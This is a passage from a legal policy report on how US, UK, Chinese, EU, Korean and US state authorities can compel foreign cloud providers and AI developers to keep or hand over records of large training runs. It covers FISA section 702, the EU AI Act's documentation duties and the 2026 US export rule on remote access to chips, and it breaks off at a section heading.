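Intelligence agencies have had a much stronger tool in section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Ordinary FISA surveillance requires a court order for each target. Under section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead submit a certification setting out their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly meets in secret and approves the certification for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves, nearly 350,000 a year according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress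 passes stopgap plan* (2026).

A target must be a non-US person whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The Singaporean developer and its Singaporean engineers would qualify, even if the agencies did not suspect them of a crime. An American engineer at the same company would not qualify, because under the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* the agencies may not intentionally target US persons anywhere.

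Once the court has approved a certification, the government can send a provider a directive. The provider must immediately supply all the information, facilities or assistance necessary for the collection, while keeping the collection secret and disturbing the customer's service as little as possible. The provider may challenge the directive before the court, which can also order it to comply and punish it for contempt. Agencies can add an engineer's account to the collection without a new court order and receive that person's communications for as long as the authority lasts.

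An investigator could learn much more from these communications than from the power logs, because an engineer might mention the model, its purpose and the customers waiting for it. It is less clear whether a directive could also cover readings from chips and power meters. Section 702 authorises the agencies to collect foreign intelligence information in general, but most of its definitions and limits concern communications.

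It is also unclear whether Section 702 covers logs that are stored in Switzerland but can be opened in Seattle. The law restricts where the target may be and does not specify where the data must be, but Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the programme as collection from domestic communications systems. Agencies also collect intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333, but that order gives them no power to compel a provider's help.

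### Are data centre operators covered?

Section 702 has always covered providers of a "remote computing service", the same term that section 2713 uses, so it has probably always covered public clouds that rent out chips. It is again less clear whether it covers the landlord of a developer that owns its chips.

In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company was not a covered provider, and the review court agreed in 2023. The published opinions conceal what the company does. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns to limit the programme, points to a *New York Times* report that identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress responded by extending the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It also added "custodians" of such companies and excluded businesses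 that mainly serve as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

As worded, the new definition includes the landlord, whose staff have access to the developer's machines. The government said it had a far smaller group in mind. Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) called the change a narrowly tailored technical amendment, and a statement in the Congressional Record (2024) described the number of technology companies concerned as "extremely small". The law firm ZwillGen objected that access to equipment was now enough by itself to meet the definition, which could bring in shared offices and even their cleaning contractors.

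Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the text. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces the proposal, which would have allowed directives to the newly covered companies only if they offered the type of service at issue in the two secret opinions. According to the Cato Institute, Congress left the proposal out of that December's defence bill. The wide definition therefore survived, limited only by the Justice Department's promise to apply it narrowly. If the *Times* was right, even the narrow version covers some data centre operators. A Swiss landlord with no American business would still be out of reach in practice.

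### The lapse in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had passed two short extensions in April while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The House rejected another short extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

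Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved a new certification on 17 March and existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that providers must still obey existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits. It cites a 2008 ruling in which the court found it could still enforce a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law had expired.

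A provider with no directive on 12 June could argue that the transition rules preserve old directives but do not permit new ones. The government might reply that the March authorisation is still in force and includes the power to issue directives. This dispute would matter to a data centre operator that the agencies had never approached.

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not greatly reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The existing orders expire on 17 March 2027. Warner thinks renewal this year is possible only as part of a larger bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November nobody had settled whether the annual defence bill would include it.

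Without renewal, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, which requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A private Singaporean company would rarely qualify, unless a government secretly controlled it.

### Could a training run count as foreign intelligence?

The collection must have a foreign target and must also seek foreign intelligence information. This term covers two kinds of information. The first relates to protecting the United States against certain threats, including attacks and other grave hostile acts by a foreign power, sabotage, international terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The second is about a foreign power or foreign territory and relates to national defence, security or foreign affairs. Information about a non-US person only has to relate to these subjects, but information about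 a US person has to be necessary to them.

If a foreign government directed the attacks on the hospitals, records of how the attackers' model was made would easily fit the first part. An innocent foreigner who holds useful information can be a target, so the developer need not have known about the attacks. If an ordinary criminal gang carried out the attacks for money, the records would fit the first part poorly, and the government seeking them would have to rely on the second.

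The second part is also the likely basis for monitoring a training run that has no link to any attack. It clearly covers a laboratory run by a foreign state. For a private developer, the government could argue that a model able to find security flaws matters to US security and that the training takes place on foreign territory. That reading would cover almost any very large training run outside the United States. A narrower reading would require the information to concern the territory itself or its government, which would exclude information about a company's rented cluster. No published decision settles which reading applies to AI, and the March ruling is still secret, although the deadline for its release passed in September.

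A regulator could not use section 702 just to check whether a developer had counted its operations correctly, because obtaining foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the collection. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 also barred agencies from collecting foreign companies' commercial secrets to give American companies an advantage.

### British technical capability notices

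The United Kingdom has a power over encryption that US prosecutors lack. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister can serve a telecommunications operator with a technical capability notice, which requires it to build and maintain the means of complying with future warrants. These can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied itself. The government still needs a warrant or other authorisation to obtain any data. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

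The Act lets ministers serve notices on companies abroad and require them to act outside the UK. An "operator" includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, including services that help to create, manage or store communications. The Act therefore covers a Seattle provider with British customers, even if its data centre is in Switzerland. A company that rents out only computing power could dispute that it offers a telecommunications service. Courts can enforce a notice against a company abroad only for some purposes, chiefly interception and obtaining data about communications.

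A retention notice, issued under a separate power, comes closer to ordering new logs, because it can require an operator to generate communications data if necessary and keep it for up to 12 months. Records of who connected to a cluster and when would likely count as communications data, but readings of its power use probably would not.

The dispute with Apple is the best public test of how far the British government can push a foreign company. In January 2025 the government ordered Apple to create a way to view fully encrypted material in its cloud backups. Cryptography Engineering's *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K*, following the *Washington Post*, describes this as a blanket capability, not one confined to a single suspect's account. Apple did not hold the keys, so it could not comply without changing its design. In February it instead withdrew the strongest form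 of backup encryption from British users, and it challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

The US government then put pressure on Britain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would have exposed Americans' data. In October, newspapers reported that ministers had served a new notice in September, limited to British users.

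The retreat suggests that a notice is hardest to sustain when it affects people with no connection to Britain. A cloud provider under a similar notice could stop offering customer-held keys to British accounts, as Apple did with end-to-end encrypted backups, but that would not give Britain access to files that a Singaporean company stores in Switzerland. To reach those files, British ministers would have to demand a change for customers worldwide, or at least for that company, and they would probably meet the same American objections.

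### Chinese duties to assist the state

China's laws impose broader duties with less outside review. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, for national security as well as criminal investigations. They must also keep network logs for at least six months, including some records that an American provider might delete.

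The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when these agencies collect data, and the agencies must first go through strict approval procedures. Officials give this approval, and no independent judge has to authorise the demand. A company can complain to a higher authority, but China's courts do not hear suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Officials can detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, even if the conduct isn't a crime.

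It is unclear whether these duties apply to a Chinese cloud provider's data centres in Singapore or Frankfurt. The parent company and its Chinese staff are clearly subject to the law, and if they can open the foreign logs from Hangzhou, an agency could order them to do so. However, the government's Global Data Security Initiative of 2020 urges states not to obtain data located in another country through companies without that country's permission. The initiative is a diplomatic statement, so a provider could not rely on it in court. Chinese providers also publish no counts of government demands comparable to Microsoft's, so outsiders cannot tell how officials act in practice.

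### Usage figures, surveillance code and the US Constitution

A government that wants to learn of training runs early could also pass a general law requiring every provider to meter and report them. Lu accepts such a law for objective figures but argues that writing code is a form of expression, so an order to build decryption or surveillance tools would compel speech. The First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship.

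Lu has good support on usage figures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld duties on banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and chip-hours are no more revealing than bank transfers. But companies now also challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech, and the outcome depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. Courts apply an intermediate test to commercial speech. The mildest test, from the *Zauderer* case of 1985, allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial statements that are not unduly burdensome.

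The leading AI case concerns a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to block it. In March 2026 a federal judge let the law stand for the time being, but applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position.

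Nine days earlier, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws, a decision that bears more directly on usage figures. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they buy. The state probably cannot make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or predict their own climate risks. One judge would have blocked all the reporting, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

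By analogy, the number of chips a provider rented out and the electricity it used are facts about its own business. An estimate of how many operations a customer performed is more like an estimate of customers' emissions, because it depends on a utilisation figure that the provider may not have. A duty to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, since it requires prediction and opinion. A law limited to metered quantities is therefore safer than one that requires the provider to describe the training run.

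The analogy probably overstates the risk, because those laws require public statements, while a provider would report to an agency in confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) suggests that courts will probably apply their most lenient review to disclosures about regulated conduct. The Congressional Research Service cautions that courts find it hard to separate conduct from speech and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld a law on this basis. The provider would have to raise the objection, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, which would exclude the Singaporean developer.

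Lu's argument about code is more doubtful. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A monitoring mandate also targets what software does, and few people would read the code as a statement of the provider's views. Telephone carriers have had to build in wiretap capability for three decades, and no court has struck down that duty as compelled speech.

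The claim is strongest for an order like the one Apple received in 2016. Apple argued that it would have to write software it considered dangerous and then sign it digitally, vouching for it to every phone that checks the signature. A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a result and leaving the method to the provider, or by supplying the software itself. The Fourth Amendment would still apply if the software opened customers' files, so whether the government gains access to content is likely to matter more than whether someone has to write code.

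Collecting usage figures may require hardly any new code. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* points out that AI chips already report their power, clock speed and temperature, though whoever controls the machines can forge the readings.

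## Record-keeping and reporting duties in AI law

A regulator that only wants to check a developer's count of training operations has no law-enforcement or intelligence purpose to support a production order or a surveillance directive. Some legislatures have therefore passed laws that require companies to create and keep records, and to show them on request, as a condition of doing business in the state. These duties apply even if no one is suspected of wrongdoing, and a company that does not accept them can sell elsewhere.

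If the Singaporean developer offers its model to customers in Germany and France, the EU's AI Act applies to it, even though the chips are in Switzerland. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules on general-purpose models cover companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The Act places these duties on the model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In the example, the provider is the Singaporean developer, not the Seattle cloud company that rented out the chips.

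The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives "market" a broad meaning that covers online access, downloads, models built into other products, and internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a criminal group trains and keeps to itself would probably fall outside the Act, and the group would be unlikely to file the paperwork even if the Act applied.

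### What the developer must write down

The duties depend partly on how many operations were used to train the model. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings further duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The cluster of 32,500 H100s from the earlier calculation would pass the lower threshold in about two hours and the higher one after nine days.

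A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations knows this before training starts, so the Commission may learn of the run while it is still under way.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* also requires the developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. The developer must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

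The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act, shows how much detail the AI Office can expect. The last column of this table fills in the relevant fields for an imaginary run of 10^26 operations.

| Field in the *Model Documentation Form* | Minimum precision | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One significant figure | 9 × 10^1 days |
| Hardware time | One significant figure | 3 × 10^6 H100 days |
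| Computation | Two significant figures | 1.0 × 10^26 operations |
| Energy | Two significant figures | 4.9 × 10^4 megawatt-hours (chips alone, at full load) |
| Model size | Two significant figures | 1.0 × 10^12 parameters |
| Training data | Two significant figures | 1.7 × 10^13 tokens |

The AI Office can check these entries against one another. Three million H100 days at the chip's top speed come to about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the declared total implies a utilisation of 39%, well within the 20% to 60% that the Joint Research Centre gives for language models. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the notification threshold, the same hardware time would imply a utilisation of 3.5%, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask how the developer had used the chips. Multiplying the last two rows together and then by six also gives about 10^26, provided the developer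 went through its data once.

The developer fills in every row of the form, so it could understate all the figures in proportion and the form would still look fine. The cloud company's invoice would show that the figures were false, but the form does not require the invoice.

Energy use is the figure most likely to come from another company's measurements. The developer may enter "N/A" if a compute or hardware provider withholds critical information, but must state what kind of information is missing. The developer may also estimate energy use from the computing it used, in which case the figure adds no independent evidence.

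Signing the Code is optional. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still document their computing and energy use and satisfy the Commission that their own method is adequate.

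### The representative and the ten-year copy

A cloud company may delete its power readings within months, but developers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to keep each version of their documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market.

Non-EU developers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they start selling there. Under the Act's 2024 text, the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for the same 10 years and give it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

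This copy is useful in a cross-border investigation because the AI Office can get it from an office in Dublin, for example, without asking Swiss or Singaporean authorities for help. But it contains only the developer's summary, and the invoices, chip logs and power readings behind that summary may still be in Switzerland.

Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the file on a model from 2024 may not exist yet.

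### Requests, evaluations and fines

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, the AI Office relied on voluntary talks with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, such talks are still the first choice, and the Commission can use its formal powers where talks fall short.

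The Commission's mildest formal power is to request a developer's documentation or "any additional information" needed to assess compliance, under Article 91. The request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer or its representative must reply.

The European Commission sent its first requests under the EU AI Act's investigatory powers in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Apparently, neither set was mainly about the amount of computing.

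Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a developer, because a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems without penalty. For models, *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that fails to comply with a request under Article 91, even if the request is simple.

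If the answers are insufficient, or if a model may pose systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* mentions access through the developer's programming interface and to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may also ask for the model's weights (its parameters), internal access at the level the developer gives its own employees, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

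Weights help to check the count of operations, since anyone who has them can count the parameters exactly, but they do not show how long the developer trained the model. Access to hosting infrastructure may not help much either, because a developer can train a model in Switzerland and run it for customers on servers in Frankfurt, while the power logs of the training run stay in Switzerland.

The implementing regulation also requires the developer to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. A Swiss law against disclosure could be such a constraint, though nobody has yet tested this. The Commission might argue that the developer accepted the risk when it chose where to locate its chips, while the developer would answer that it cannot change foreign criminal law.

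A developer that ignores a request, answers falsely or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

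The Commission could have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. Its stronger threat is to restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This threat only works on a developer that cares about European customers.

### The July 2026 amendments

In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act to add inspections for some AI systems, but left the powers to request information and evaluate models unchanged. The new Article 75a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets AI Office staff enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its employees and seal its offices. The AI Office can also order the company to retain documents.

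These powers cover products such as a chatbot whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. They do not cover models themselves. But if inspectors came across training records while inspecting a chatbot, they could perhaps use them to enforce the rules on models, because the amendment limits use of the information only to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

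Inspectors may examine records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", but this wording does not settle whether they may use a computer in Dublin to open files held in Switzerland. They have no site to inspect if the developer is Singaporean and has no premises in the EU, and they may not enter a cloud company's building merely because the developer rents chips there.

### Why the cloud company is left out

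Requests, evaluations and fines under the AI Act's model rules all apply to the developer, so the Commission cannot send the Seattle cloud company an Article 91 request about a customer's training run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so each can receive requests as a developer, but the Commission may ask only for what it needs to assess the company's own compliance. The Commission cannot use the e-Evidence Regulation instead, because that regulation serves criminal investigations and the AI Act punishes developers with administrative fines.

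The AI Office therefore has to rely on evidence from the developer it is checking. It can partly address this problem by asking the developer for records made by its cloud company. "Any additional information" could include the cloud company's invoices, which the developer can normally download, and a usage statement that the cloud company signs. The developer would have to authorise that statement, and its consent would lift the US restrictions on disclosure. A developer that refused to request the statement would appear to be hiding something.

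A cloud company could also volunteer documents, though this might breach its contract or local law. If the Commission used the documents to fine the developer, the developer's outside lawyers could normally see them.

None of this helps with a training run that the developer never declared. To learn of one, the AI Office depends on tips. Mätzler reports that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other people's models. An employee who knows about a secret run could use the whistleblower tool, but the Act does not require a cloud company to detect or report such a run.

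### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU law, it covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users. Its safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, that also meet criteria on technology and risk. Companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

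A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three tests set by government decree: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. A foreign developer could train a model above the compute threshold and still be too small to need a representative.

The ministry can demand documents from a company it suspects of breaking the main duties, and its officials can visit the company's premises and inspect its books. On paper, these inspections give it more power over developers than the AI Office has. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A developer that does not want to hand over its chip logs could treat the fine as a minor expense.

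The law applies to companies that develop and offer AI, or use it in their products and services. A cloud company that only rents out chips seems to do neither.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, concentrate on safety plans and accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

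A California developer does not have to tell the state how many operations it used in training, or even that it has passed the threshold. If it blacks out parts of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and has a general power to subpoena documents in an investigation. California could therefore probably obtain training records from a developer it suspected of a violation, if it could enforce the subpoena against the company.

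New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Through registration, the state at least learns which of these companies exist and whom to contact.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will almost certainly need to see some internal records. Whether those include chip logs will depend on the developer's safety commitments, and an audit of safety practices may not require a count of computing operations.

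| Law | Who answers | What an authority can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer or its EU representative | Documentation, including operations and hardware time, and any further information needed to assess compliance |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Company that develops or uses AI | Safety results; other documents and inspections on suspicion |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Incident reports and risk summaries; training records probably by subpoena |
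| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Registration details and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Safety disclosures; audits from 2028 |

### The US proposal to make cloud companies report

The United States came closest to a reporting duty for cloud companies in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce issued the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were, known as a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, and to report certain large training runs.

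The identity checks would have covered the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. The company would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. It would also have had to report a training run once it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. It would then have had 15 days to send the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip.

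This would have covered most of what investigators want to know about the Swiss training run. The Seattle company would have routinely sent the information to the U.S. government, and Ohio's prosecutors might have had a name before they opened a case. Canada would still have had to ask the United States for the information.

*Proposed requirements to mitigate risks posed by malicious use* notes that the identity checks and reports also extended to foreign resellers. The Department proposed to regulate resellers indirectly, by requiring the US company to make sure that they checked their customers and passed on reports of training runs, and to stop dealing with those that refused. Because these duties would reach the reseller through its contract with the US company, the United States would not have to enforce anything in the reseller's country. The reseller might still have to choose between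 keeping its American supplier and complying with its own country's privacy law.

The Department asked for comments by 29 April 2024. The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. By then the part on training runs had lost its main legal basis because Executive Order 14110 had been revoked. The identity checks are based on an earlier order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so a future administration could revive them more easily.

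A revived rule would still face Salgado and Litt's objection under the Stored Communications Act, because a department's rule cannot override an Act of Congress. Congress could remove the problem by writing the reporting duty into a statute.

### SB 1047 and the federal bills of 2026

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster, whether their customers were foreign or American. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log the IP addresses and times of access.

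Cluster operators would have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request, but not to send reports to the state. This is close to the record-keeping role that Heim and colleagues recommend. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down a customer's computing promptly, which is a much heavier duty.

The bill defined a cluster as having a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier. The 32,500 chips in the Swiss example have about a third of that speed, but in 90 days they can complete a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the bill began to regulate models. A developer could therefore have avoided the checks by using a smaller cluster for longer.

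Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. His objection had little to do with the duties on clusters, but SB 53, which the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote the following year, omits them, including the customer checks.

Congress has not taken them up in its main AI bills either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion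 draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These provisions concern developers and their models, and none would make a cloud company identify its customers or report a training run. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might see training records directly, so the cloud company's copy would matter less for any developer that admits the evaluators. For a foreign developer that trains abroad and sells nothing in the United States, the cloud company would remain the better source of records. The duties that bind data centres abroad come from export controls on their chips.

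## Export controls that require foreign data centres to keep records

A Swiss company that runs its own data centre and sells nothing in the United States is at little risk from a US subpoena or surveillance directive. But if it rents out AI chips, they are probably American designs, and it will want newer ones within a few years. The United States can put conditions on the sale and use of these chips, such as requiring the data centre to find out who its customers are and show its chip supplier the results. The Department of Commerce extended this method to rented computing power in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

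### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the main US export control system. Its regulations require a licence for sensitive goods, software and technology, depending on the destination, the user and the use. A company may need a licence for an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A chip that entered Switzerland legally in 2024 can therefore need a licence in 2027 if its user or use changes, even if it stays in the same rack.

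The regulations also cover many goods made outside the United States. The "foreign direct product rule" covers NVIDIA's H100 chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, because they depend on American technology. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide version of this provision for advanced chips. Such a chip remains under US law even if a foreign company builds it into a server, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

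BIS enforces these rules against foreign companies. BIS's *News and Updates* reports a June 2026 settlement with the German company Bosch, which had sold about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the necessary licence. Although Bosch reported the violations itself, it agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods. A small Swiss company with no American assets could ignore such a penalty, but BIS could also put the company on the Entity List, and suppliers anywhere would then need a licence to send it controlled American goods.

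### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Renting access to chips seemed to fall outside these rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

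Another article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies there built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably also sent some of the chips on to China.

BIS says its new rule stops Chinese companies from avoiding chip export controls by renting chips instead of buying them. It calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company that may not buy the chips without a licence gains much the same advantage by renting them. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the rule and BIS's official justification, large amounts of rented computing power can train or run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

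### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to some data centres outside the United States. The sender needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

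Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 at its 16-bit speed, so a restricted company passes the threshold with 758 H100s, or with 223 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips.

This is very little computing power compared with the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation, the calculation for H100s is:

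- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17
- 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second in practice
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

The cluster of 32,500 H100s in the Swiss example has about 43 times the threshold capacity. A cluster at the threshold would pass the EU's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models in four days, but would take over a year to reach 10^25. The rule thus covers many customers that are fine-tuning existing models or running finished ones. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

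Because total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A data centre has to know how much computing capacity each restricted company can use, but does not have to count the operations the company runs.

A data centre also cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A Chinese company with 400 H100s in Zurich and 400 in Frankfurt would be over the limit if the two sites were linked in this way. It is unclear whether a data centre would have to add together the chips of two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400.

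The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter files a report with BIS. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

### New customers and the February deadline

A data centre that bought its chips legally may later take on a Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a licence if it takes restricted companies over the threshold. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if somebody else imported them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt, so the Seattle provider's Swiss data centre has the same duty as a Swiss competitor's.

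Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to a data centre that applies in time but receives no answer.

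### What a data centre must know about its customers

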